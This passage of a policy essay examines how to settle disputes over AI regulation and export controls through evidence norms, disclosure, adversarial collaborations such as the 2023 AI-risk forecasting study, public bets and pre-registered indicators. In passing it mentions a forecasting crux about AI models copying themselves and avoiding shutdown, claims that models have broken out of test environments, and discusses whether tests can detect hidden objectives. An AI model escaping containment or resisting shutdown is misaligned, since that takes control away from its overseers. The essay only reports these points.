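However, the norms require speakers to give their best estimate, not to prove it. Suppose a rule will prevent 40 incidents, but a critic thinks it will also cause 50 by making operators careless. If the critic has a 20 percent chance of being right, and carelessness otherwise causes no incidents, the rule will cause 10 incidents on average (0.2 × 50), far fewer than it prevents. The rule would do more harm than good on average only if the critic were more than 80 percent likely to be right. Legislators can act on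 such a judgement without proof, but they need some idea of the probability and size of the harm.

A more serious worry is that opponents of a rule will keep asking for more evidence in order to delay it. Casper and colleagues describe how industries did this over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed calls for caution and ask readers to guess who said what. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

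People who sincerely want more evidence would use much the same words as people who want delay, so the similarity between the quotations is less informative than whether those who call for evidence help to provide it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on possible federal AI rules and other requests for information about AI. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many.

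Tran and colleagues say these results conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The results don't establish that the industry intends to delay. A company may be describing its own operations, for which there is nothing to cite, and a comment with ten citations can be worse than one with four. A better test is to ask those who want more evidence what evidence would satisfy them, who could collect it and by when. If they can't answer, legislators have little reason to wait.

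The norms also put people who follow them at a disadvantage. A campaigner who says a law might delay new models by one to four weeks will get less attention than one who says it will hand the future to China. People can also abuse the norms by demanding dates and sizes only from their opponents. Speakers have little reason to change unless the people who give them a platform or money insist on it.

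### Who should bear the burden of proof

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate, with structured arguments and evidence that governments could check, that their models are safe. One advantage is that developers know most about their own models. But *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing, argues that current tests can't establish some of the things governments want to know, such as whether a model has hidden objectives. If developers had to prove that their models had none, they might be unable to release any advanced model. Some safety advocates would welcome that result, but they should then defend the requirement as a ban.

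Putting the whole burden of proof on regulators has the opposite problem, because they would have to prove that a new kind of model was dangerous before they could require anyone to test it.

Casper and colleagues suggest a position between these two. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they also see it as a reason to adopt process rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and have outsiders assess risks.

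This is a sensible starting point, but it makes process rules look safer than they are. Casper and colleagues call the risk that a registration rule would burden the wrong companies "practically negligible" but don't estimate it. Much of Europe's data protection law governs how companies handle data, but Johnson and colleagues found that websites dropped smaller vendors when enforcement began. Registration is probably much less burdensome, but supporters should still estimate the costs of a process rule, as they would expect opponents to estimate its benefits.

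The burden of proof should also be heavier for anyone proposing a step that would be hard to undo, whether it adds a restriction or removes one. Congress can repeal a reporting requirement, and developers will stop filing reports. But lifting export controls would not close the factories that Chinese companies had built in response. Publishing a dangerous model's weights can't be undone either, because people will have copied them.

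Whoever holds the relevant data should have to produce it. Only developers know how many days a safety law adds to a release, and only the government knows how long companies wait for it to examine their models. If either withholds its figures, legislators shouldn't count the lack of evidence in its favour.

### How hearings, journals and funders could enforce disclosure

Congressional committees can require disclosure as a condition of testifying. The House of Representatives already makes outside witnesses disclose certain government grants and contracts. Committees could also ask witnesses to disclose their shareholdings, clients, major donors and any job they are negotiating. Those disclosures would have added little about Huang, whose interest in Nvidia was well known. They would be more useful for academics and think-tank researchers, including safety advocates whose donors own shares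 in Anthropic.

Committees could also ask each witness who predicts a backfire to put the outcome, its size and its date in writing, and invite the witness back when the date arrives. The committees' power to obtain documents may matter even more, because it could expose strategic use of backfire arguments. At the December 2026 hearing on Nvidia, Tim Scott said he would demand that the company preserve all its records and correspondence on the matter, according to Hendrix. But disclosure rules for hearings don't cover private lobbying, such as Huang's closed-door meeting with senators a year earlier, which Fortune (2025) reported.

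Agencies that invite public comments could require people to mark evidence produced by their own organisation. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 38 of 779 commenters made 55 percent of all citations to their own organisations' work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so the practice isn't limited to industry. Citing your own research is fine, but a regulator should be able to see easily when a claim and its evidence come from the same organisation.

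Journals can refuse to publish authors who conceal their interests, and correct the record when they find out later. Casper and colleagues give the example of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them.

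Journals can't solve the problem alone, because much of the research that regulators see hasn't reached a journal yet. About 42 percent of the research citations in Tran's sample were to preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Preprint sites and the agencies that receive preprints as evidence could ask for the same disclosures as journals do.

Funders have the most influence over advocates who would otherwise ignore the norms. They could require grantees to name their main donors whenever they testify or publish, and to estimate a project's possible harms as well as its benefits. But funders often want a particular answer too, so grant agreements should guarantee that researchers can publish results the funder dislikes. Funders should publish these agreements so that others can check them.

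## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI

Even when both sides disclose their interests and specify the date and size of the effects they predict, they can interpret the results to suit themselves. Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. People who expect different results from a study work together to design and run it, and they say in advance what each possible result would mean.

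### How it works

1. The two sides state their disagreement. Each describes the other's view until the other accepts the description, and they agree on a question they would answer differently.
2. They look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute.
3. They agree on a test, and each side writes down how it would interpret every likely result, including those it doesn't expect.
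4. They appoint an arbiter both sides trust, who records their predictions, keeps the data and settles quarrels about the design.
5. They publish the results together, with separate comments on anything they still dispute.

Finding cruxes is often the hardest part of an adversarial collaboration. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Two people arguing about chip controls might disagree about what counts as an advanced chip, how many chips Huawei makes, whether extra sales would help it make more, or whether it is right to hold back another country's industry. A joint study can help with the factual and causal questions, but it can't settle the moral one.

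A question can also sound important without being a crux. The data page for the Forecasting Research Institute's AI risk study, *adversarial collab*, gives the example of a forecaster called Eve, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent. Eve thought there was a 15 percent chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but such a breach would not have changed Eve's 3 percent forecast.

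### Two examples from psychology

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments on a well-known mistake about probability. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

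Ralph Hertwig thought people would stop making the mistake if they were asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description, as long as the wording was clear. He suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include anyone who was either. Daniel Kahneman, who had made the Linda problem famous with Amos Tversky, disagreed. They tested new wordings with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and people still made the mistake with at least one wording that Hertwig had expected to prevent it. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what this meant, and each wrote his own discussion of the results.

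Their article also set out rules for others who want to try the method. Both sides should expect the first study to be inconclusive and allow each other to propose another, because people tend to think of new objections once they see a result they dislike. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.

Kahneman and Gary Klein collaborated without running a shared experiment. Klein studied firefighters and admired how they made good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. After seven or eight years of discussion, they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which describes when each of them was right. They agreed that intuition is trustworthy when a situation offers reliable cues and people have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn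 them. A fire commander may meet both conditions, but someone picking stocks or predicting politics decades ahead doesn't. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Both kinds of collaboration could be useful in disputes about AI. People who disagree about how export controls affected patents could agree on a shared test. Those who disagree about whether AI rules entrench large companies could instead map their disagreement, since Sacks may be right about licences and Amodei may be right about exemptions for small developers.

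Researchers have also used adversarial collaboration to study political bias, where each side has reason to distrust the other's experiments. Bowes (2025) describes two studies with a total of 6,181 participants that tested three rival hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how readily people update their beliefs in response to evidence. The article's subtitle, "The answer depends on the question", suggests that a joint study may not produce a single winner.

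### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

The best-known attempt to apply the method to AI took place in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

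| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety researchers and researchers who knew about AI |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

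Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting competitions. The institute chose the sceptics from a larger tournament it had run in 2022 and found the concerned participants largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Open Philanthropy had an interest in the subject, but the report discloses its role, and the results didn't favour its side.

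Over eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every fortnight, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions that people could answer in about ten minutes each, and chose four for closer study.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if it didn't. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

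### Why views moved so little

The participants seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other group had written. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and a person can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is, but eight more weeks of explanation would probably not have made much difference.

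This is partly because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently expect to become much more worried. They can allow at most a 10 percent chance that some discovery will raise their estimate to 1 percent. A 20 percent chance would by itself put their present estimate at 0.2 percent or more (0.20 × 1 percent). Two people with very different estimates will therefore rarely find one question that both expect to bring them together.

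The groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics cared most about whether AI would seek power in harmful ways and whether people would develop new lethal technologies, while concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI do what people intend. Near-term economic growth, which often comes up in public arguments about AI, was a weak crux for both groups.

The groups had a deeper disagreement about how to think about the future. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The groups' estimates were closer for the next thousand years than for the period up to 2100. Over the thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI at 30 percent, and the concerned group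 put it at 40 percent.

Some of the small change in estimates had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4. This is also relevant to whether warnings backfire, since these three thought public alarm had made a catastrophe less likely.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because they were predicting a break with the past, while the sceptics could point to history. Another replied that this was probably right, but that an argument that doesn't persuade smart people with good track records probably isn't good enough. The second reader also thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because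 being right would make them some of the most important people in history.

### How the institute's forecasts have fared

Later events weakened the argument that relied on the sceptics' good track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that standard by 2025. But the institute found no correlation between how accurate people had been on short-term questions and how much danger they expected by 2100. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

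In 2025 the institute began surveying a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a year later an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

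In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with what happened and found that experts on the panel had mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Both groups were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose somewhat over nine months. On a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody had asked them to argue with opponents in between, so events may persuade superforecasters more than debate does. Asking the original 22 participants for new estimates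 would take little effort, and would be especially useful now that models have broken out of test environments. Those escapes don't necessarily meet the conditions of the METR crux, but they are the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics said they wanted.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credited the institute with revising its report after a reader found an error in how it had framed a survey question. People running a joint study should have both sides check the wording of the questions before anyone answers them, when errors are still easy to fix.

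Future collaborations may be able to test many more cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI could quickly forecast hundreds of candidate questions, leaving people to examine the best. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024, and an arbiter would have to consider whether a model built by one of the parties was a suitable judge.

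### What two opposing camps agreed on

In November 2025 three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The other three think it will probably transform the world within a decade. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

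Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Both camps thought AI could soon beat experts on most existing tests and still fail to book a flight in 2029. They agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably follow human values, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They also wanted developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to check their models, and whistleblowers to have better protection. Legislators could therefore adopt some rules without deciding which camp is right about the future. However, the developers who would pay for the audits had no part in the statement.

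Large disagreements remained. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect that the need to learn from the real world will slow it. The two sides also disagree about whether people could control a very powerful AI with the wrong goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's positions, including the view that society should give speculative risks a low priority.

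The statement had no shared test or arbiter, so it was closer to Kahneman and Klein's map than to the Linda experiments. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. If two camps expect much the same events until 2029, those events will provide little evidence about which camp is right about the 2030s.

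Agreement between opponents doesn't prove that a claim is accurate either. In the statement, the authors also predicted that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". That looked doubtful within a year. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. The authors could argue that mathematics isn't science or that people chose the problems, but their prediction would have been clearer if they had defined "independently" beforehand.

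The authors promised to develop measures that would show early which future was arriving. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed testing AI on long, messy real-world tasks. No *AI 2027* author co-wrote it, so both camps would still have to agree on what the results would mean.

### A joint study of the Entity List

The conflicting findings on patents are a good subject for an adversarial collaboration, because the dispute is narrow and the data exist. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese firms filed fewer patents after the US government put them on its Entity List, while Zhang and colleagues found that they filed more. The two teams could agree to test whether firms filed more or fewer patents for inventions in the three years after listing than they would have otherwise.

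The two teams would begin by finding out why their published results differ. Each team chose a sample of firms, a way of counting patents and a statistical method. If each choice has two versions, there are eight combinations. Two of them reproduce the published findings, and the other six would help show which choices account for the difference. Suppose Zhang's 66 percent increase fell to 10 percent when the teams counted only patents for inventions. Most of the increase would then have come from other types of patent, which Chinese officials examine less thoroughly.

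The teams would then agree on one main analysis. They might include every listed firm with usable records, whether or not its shares are publicly traded, count only invention patents, and compare each firm with unlisted firms that had previously filed similar numbers of patents. Each team already knows what its own data show and could be tempted to favour a method that protects its result. The arbiter could prevent this by hiding which firms were listed until the teams had settled the method. The teams should also apply the method to patents filed in years that neither study covered.

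Before the arbiter reveals the results, the teams would sign a table like this one.

| Result | What both teams agree to conclude |
|---|---|
| Clearly fewer patents in all the main groups of firms | Listing reduced patenting, and Zhang's increase came from its sample or its way of counting |
| Clearly more patents in all the main groups | Listing increased patenting, and Cao's decrease doesn't apply to listed firms in general |
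| Fewer among firms with American research partners, more among the rest | Each team was right about a different kind of firm |
| Too uncertain to tell | Neither team will cite the study as support |

Each team should write down which result it expects. The teams should also define "clearly," for example as a change of at least 5 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero.

A decisive result would stop officials and lobbyists from each picking the patent study they preferred, but it would not settle whether export controls have backfired. Even if listed firms filed more patents, their suppliers might have filed fewer, and China might still have ended up with less computing power.

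### When many teams analyse the same data

Two teams can agree on a method that happens to give an unusual answer. They can check for this by giving the same data to many other teams and letting each choose its own method. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of their estimates showed a clear decrease in support, about a sixth showed a clear increase, and the rest showed no clear effect. The organisers recorded the choices each team made, but these explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the numerical results.

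Eight combinations may therefore not explain the gap between Cao and Zhang, because the important differences may lie in dozens of small decisions, such as how to treat a firm that changed its name. Still, if 35 out of 40 new teams found that listing reduced patenting, readers would have good reason to treat Zhang's result as an outlier. If the teams split evenly, neither study would be a sound basis for policy.

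Such projects can also show whether researchers' opinions affect their findings. Borjas and Breznau (2024) reanalysed the immigration project and found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more favourable effects than teams who opposed it. In a many-team study of the Entity List, analysts should therefore state their views on export controls before they receive the data.

But extra teams can't correct a flaw in the data they share. Suppose Chinese subsidies raised patenting by 20 percent at listed firms, but the data didn't record the subsidies. Forty teams might all mistake the effect of the subsidies for an effect of listing, and their agreement would make the mistake look more convincing. A vague question, by contrast, can make teams disagree. In an earlier project, 29 teams studied whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Auspurg and Brüderl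 (2021) argued that much of the disagreement arose because the teams had interpreted the question differently.

### Refusal and delay

Academics might join the patent study because a joint article would help their careers, but a company has much less to gain. If Nvidia took part and the study found that controls had worked, its opponents would quote the result at hearings. If the study supported Nvidia, critics might still say the company had influenced it. Nvidia's lawyers would probably also object to executives writing down what would change their minds while Congress was investigating the company.

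Refusal is only weak evidence that a speaker doubts the claim, because there are honest reasons to decline, including the amount of work involved. A comment on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration* recalls an earlier contest for such projects where coordination took a lot of effort and many teams dropped out. AI may make the work easier, though it won't help if a party prefers to keep the question open. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have tried using AI to help opposing scientists in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

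The organisers may not need the companies to take part. Mueller thinks export controls are strengthening America's rival and McGuire thinks they are working, and neither sells chips. They could represent the two positions, and the organisers could ask Nvidia only for sales data. But people who volunteer to work with opponents may be more moderate than the rest of their camp, so an agreement between them won't always bind or persuade anyone else.

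Some parties would gladly join a collaboration if policy stayed the same while it ran. Suppose a new safety rule would cost a developer $10 million a month, and legislators postpone it until a two-year study is finished. The developer saves $240 million even if the study eventually finds that the rule works. When a rule is already in force, delay helps those who benefit from the rule. Anthropic, for instance, benefits from chip controls for as long as a study of them continues.

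Legislators should therefore not delay a decision for a collaboration unless they would have delayed it anyway. The participants can agree on a deadline and let the arbiter publish whatever exists by then, including a record of who withdrew and when. A company that holds essential data could give it to the arbiter at the start, so that the study could continue if the company withdrew.

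## Public bets and indicators fixed in advance

Two people can agree on a bet in a social media thread, while a joint study takes months of cooperation. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt complained on X that people were exaggerating what AI could do, and ended up betting against Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt would pay Besiroglu $750 if, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that were as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay Litt $250.

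### What a bet adds to an argument

The stakes give a rough idea of how confident each man was. Besiroglu could win three times what he might lose, so the bet was worth taking if he thought his chance of winning was above 25 percent. Litt needed to think his was above 75 percent. Before the bet, Litt's followers knew only that he was sceptical. Both men had to commit to a deadline and a standard, which people who call AI overhyped or unstoppable seldom do.

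Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years before the bet's deadline. No AI paper had met his standard yet, but OpenAI had just announced a set of new mathematical results, and he expected a paper to meet it very soon. He had thought AI lacked abilities it would need for good research. AI acquired some of them faster than he expected and made up for others with abilities no human has. His explanation is more useful than the $750 because other sceptics can learn from it which assumption failed.

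### The bet on metal prices

The best-known bet of this kind began in 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought a growing population would exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, so prices would fall. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

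Simon and Ehrlich bet $200 on each of five metals and agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices after ten years. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that if copper fell by 24 percent, for example, Ehrlich would owe $48 for it. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

Many people have since treated the result as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won in 61.6 percent of them. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods he could have chosen.

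Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, then measured prices by how long an American worker had to work to buy the metals, and found that Simon won 54.2 percent of the periods up to 2019. They also dropped the years when the United States was at war, because the original contract was void if the bet ended during a war, and this raised Simon's share to 69.9 percent. But they counted Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars, although Congress declared war in none of them.

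So the winner depends on the starting year, how the prices are adjusted and which years are left out, and these analysts made those choices after the prices were known. The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the periods overlap. The periods 1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years, for example, so Kiel's 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades. Our World in Data looked at separate decades and found that each man would have won about half the time. It also argued that the bet was a poor test, since both men were making claims about the long run. Prices have hardly changed in more than a century, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year, which fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's.

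Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a rematch. *Truth Serum*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, reports that Simon would have lost after 1994 on only one of the indicators he preferred, skin cancer. His list also included life expectancy. Ehrlich and his colleague Stephen Schneider had their own list, and whoever picks the indicators has a large advantage.

Making many bets reduces the role of luck, but a betting record also needs to include the odds so that readers can judge how much insight the wins required. Caplan wrote on Econlib that a single bet mixes insight with luck but that his own record, 21 wins and no losses, was almost all insight. However, someone who accepts only bets with a 95 percent chance of success will win 21 in a row about a third of the time (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). One of Caplan's wins was a bet that Elizabeth Warren wouldn't become president, on which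 he risked $100 to win $50.

### Vague terms and unequal wallets

Gary Marcus, who accuses AI's doomsayers of fuelling hype, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Their December 2024 article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

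At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91 percent confident (10 ÷ 11) that he will win. But both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Someone who would have donated $20,000 anyway loses little by that, so the odds are weaker evidence of confidence than they would be if the loser paid the winner.

Three of the tasks are to write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and make "Nobel-caliber" discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage can't win without at least one of these, because the other seven tasks aren't enough. Well-read people disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer, so the result may depend on the judges, who have broad discretion. The mathematical task was easier to define precisely. At first, AI had to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check.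 After Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed this to 20 papers from different fields that build on results already in a computer-readable library, and required AI to get all 20 right.

The bet is still open in December 2026. Soon after it began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. At the end of 2025, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task but couldn't yet do any four of the ten. AI has advanced a good deal since. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI used its GPT-6 Astra model to formalise and verify another model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The bet's mathematical task requires the same skill, but applied 20 times.

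The bet has already been useful in one argument. In September 2026, Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived" without defining it, and Marcus replied by pointing to the ten tasks.

Some bets have precise terms that measure the wrong thing. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would win $25,000 if it happened and lose $5,000 if it didn't. They defined a crash as at least two of these: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Remmelt has almost certainly lost, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August and Nvidia's is larger still. But Anthropic could have lost 99 percent of that revenue and stayed above its threshold, so investors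 could have suffered a severe crash without Remmelt winning.

In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor defended the large stakes because small bets are a cheap way to look serious. A reader answered that the stake should be judged relative to the person's income, and Remmelt mentioned not having a high one. A stake of $5,000 is a tenth of a year's pay for someone who earns $50,000 but a thousandth for someone who earns $5 million. A venture capitalist could therefore offer a campaigner a large bet as a publicity stunt, and a refusal would be weak evidence of what the campaigner believes.

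Remmelt later said publicly that the chance of a crash was one in eight. By that estimate the bet was a bad one, because it would lose Remmelt $1,250 on average (25,000 ÷ 8 − 5,000 × 7 ÷ 8).

### An indicator for export controls

People who can't afford to bet can still publish a probability. For that they need a pre-registered indicator, meaning a measure, date and threshold published before anyone knows the outcome, with what each result would imply. One for the dispute over chip controls might look like this:

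- **Measure:** the combined computing power of all AI chips made in mainland China during 2028, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s.
- **Source:** Epoch AI's central estimate. If Epoch AI stops publishing one, the median estimate of three analysts whom both sides named in advance.
- **Threshold:** 3 million, about 3.4 times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.
- **Date:** 30 June 2029, using the latest estimate available that day.

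The threshold is only an example. The back-up source matters because data can become unavailable. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors expected to lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the tests used in the bet.

Suppose critics of the controls give a 70 percent chance that output will reach 3 million, and defenders give 25 percent. A common way to score forecasts is to count the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better.

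| | Critics (70%) | Defenders (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output reaches 3 million | (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 | (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 |
| Output falls short | (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49 | (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 |

This method discourages exaggeration. If the critics believe 70 percent and say so, they should expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If they claim to be certain, they should expect 0.30, because they would score 1 in the three cases out of ten where they were wrong. The score on a single question depends heavily on luck, so each side should answer a few dozen.

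### Why the better forecast doesn't prove the cause

If output reaches 3 million, the critics will have made the better forecast, but they won't have shown that the controls backfired. Subsidies or booming demand for AI might have raised output, and without the controls it might have reached 4 million. In that case the controls would have cut Chinese output by a quarter, even though the critics won the bet. Defenders could also win because an earthquake closed a large factory, which wouldn't show that the controls had worked.

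Comparing different kinds of chipmaking equipment would come closer to showing whether the controls cause Chinese companies to make their own. The United States restricts sales of the machines needed for advanced chips but lets China buy many of those used for older ones. If the controls have this effect, Chinese production of the restricted kinds should grow faster than Chinese production of the rest. Liu and colleagues used the same method, called difference-in-differences, to study the 2007 rule.

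Suppose Chinese companies made 100 machines of the restricted kinds in 2021 and 600 in 2028, while their output of unrestricted kinds rose from 1,000 to 3,000. If output of the restricted kinds would also have tripled without the controls, to 300, then the controls account for the other 300. But suppose that without the controls China would also have imported 1,000 such machines in 2028, and it instead imported none. It then got 600 new machines that year instead of 1,300, so the controls hurt its chipmakers even though they helped its equipment makers.

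The comparison could still mislead, because Beijing probably gives more money to companies that make substitutes for restricted machines, and those companies may have hired some of their engineers from makers of unrestricted machines. Both would make the controls seem to stimulate growth more than they do. Researchers should check whether the two groups grew at similar rates before the controls, and should look at subsidies separately.

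### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Legislators want to know what a bill would do before they vote on it, and conditional forecasts could help. Forecasters could estimate how likely Chinese output is to reach 3 million if Congress passes one of the pending chip bills, and how likely if it doesn't. Scorers would later grade only the forecast whose condition came true.

The difference between the two answers can be a badly wrong estimate of the bill's effect when the circumstances that lead Congress to pass it also affect Chinese output. Suppose Chinese chipmaking is equally likely to boom or stagnate next year, and Congress is much more likely to pass the bill if chipmaking booms.

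| Chinese chipmaking next year | Chance the bill passes | Chance of 3 million with the bill | Chance of 3 million without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booms | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Stagnates | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The bill lowers the chance of reaching 3 million by ten percentage points whether chipmaking booms or stagnates. But if the bill passes, there is an 80 percent chance that chipmaking has boomed, so a good forecaster will put the chance of reaching 3 million at 58 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10). If the bill fails, the chance of a boom is only 20 percent, and the forecaster will say 32 percent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20). Both forecasts are right, but comparing them makes a helpful bill appear to raise the chance by 26 points.

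Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about each circumstance separately, as in the table, or by waiting until just before the vote, when forecasters know whether there has been a boom. Neither method helps if legislators act on secret intelligence that forecasters don't have. Random choice would remove the problem. Congress won't decide a bill at random, but an agency that can inspect only half the companies it suspects of smuggling chips could choose them by lottery.

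### Indicators for three other disputes

The next table lists a possible indicator for each of three other backfire claims. The thresholds in the last two columns are again examples, and a result between them would count against neither side.

| Claim | What to measure | Who collects it | Result that counts against the claim | Result that counts against those who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
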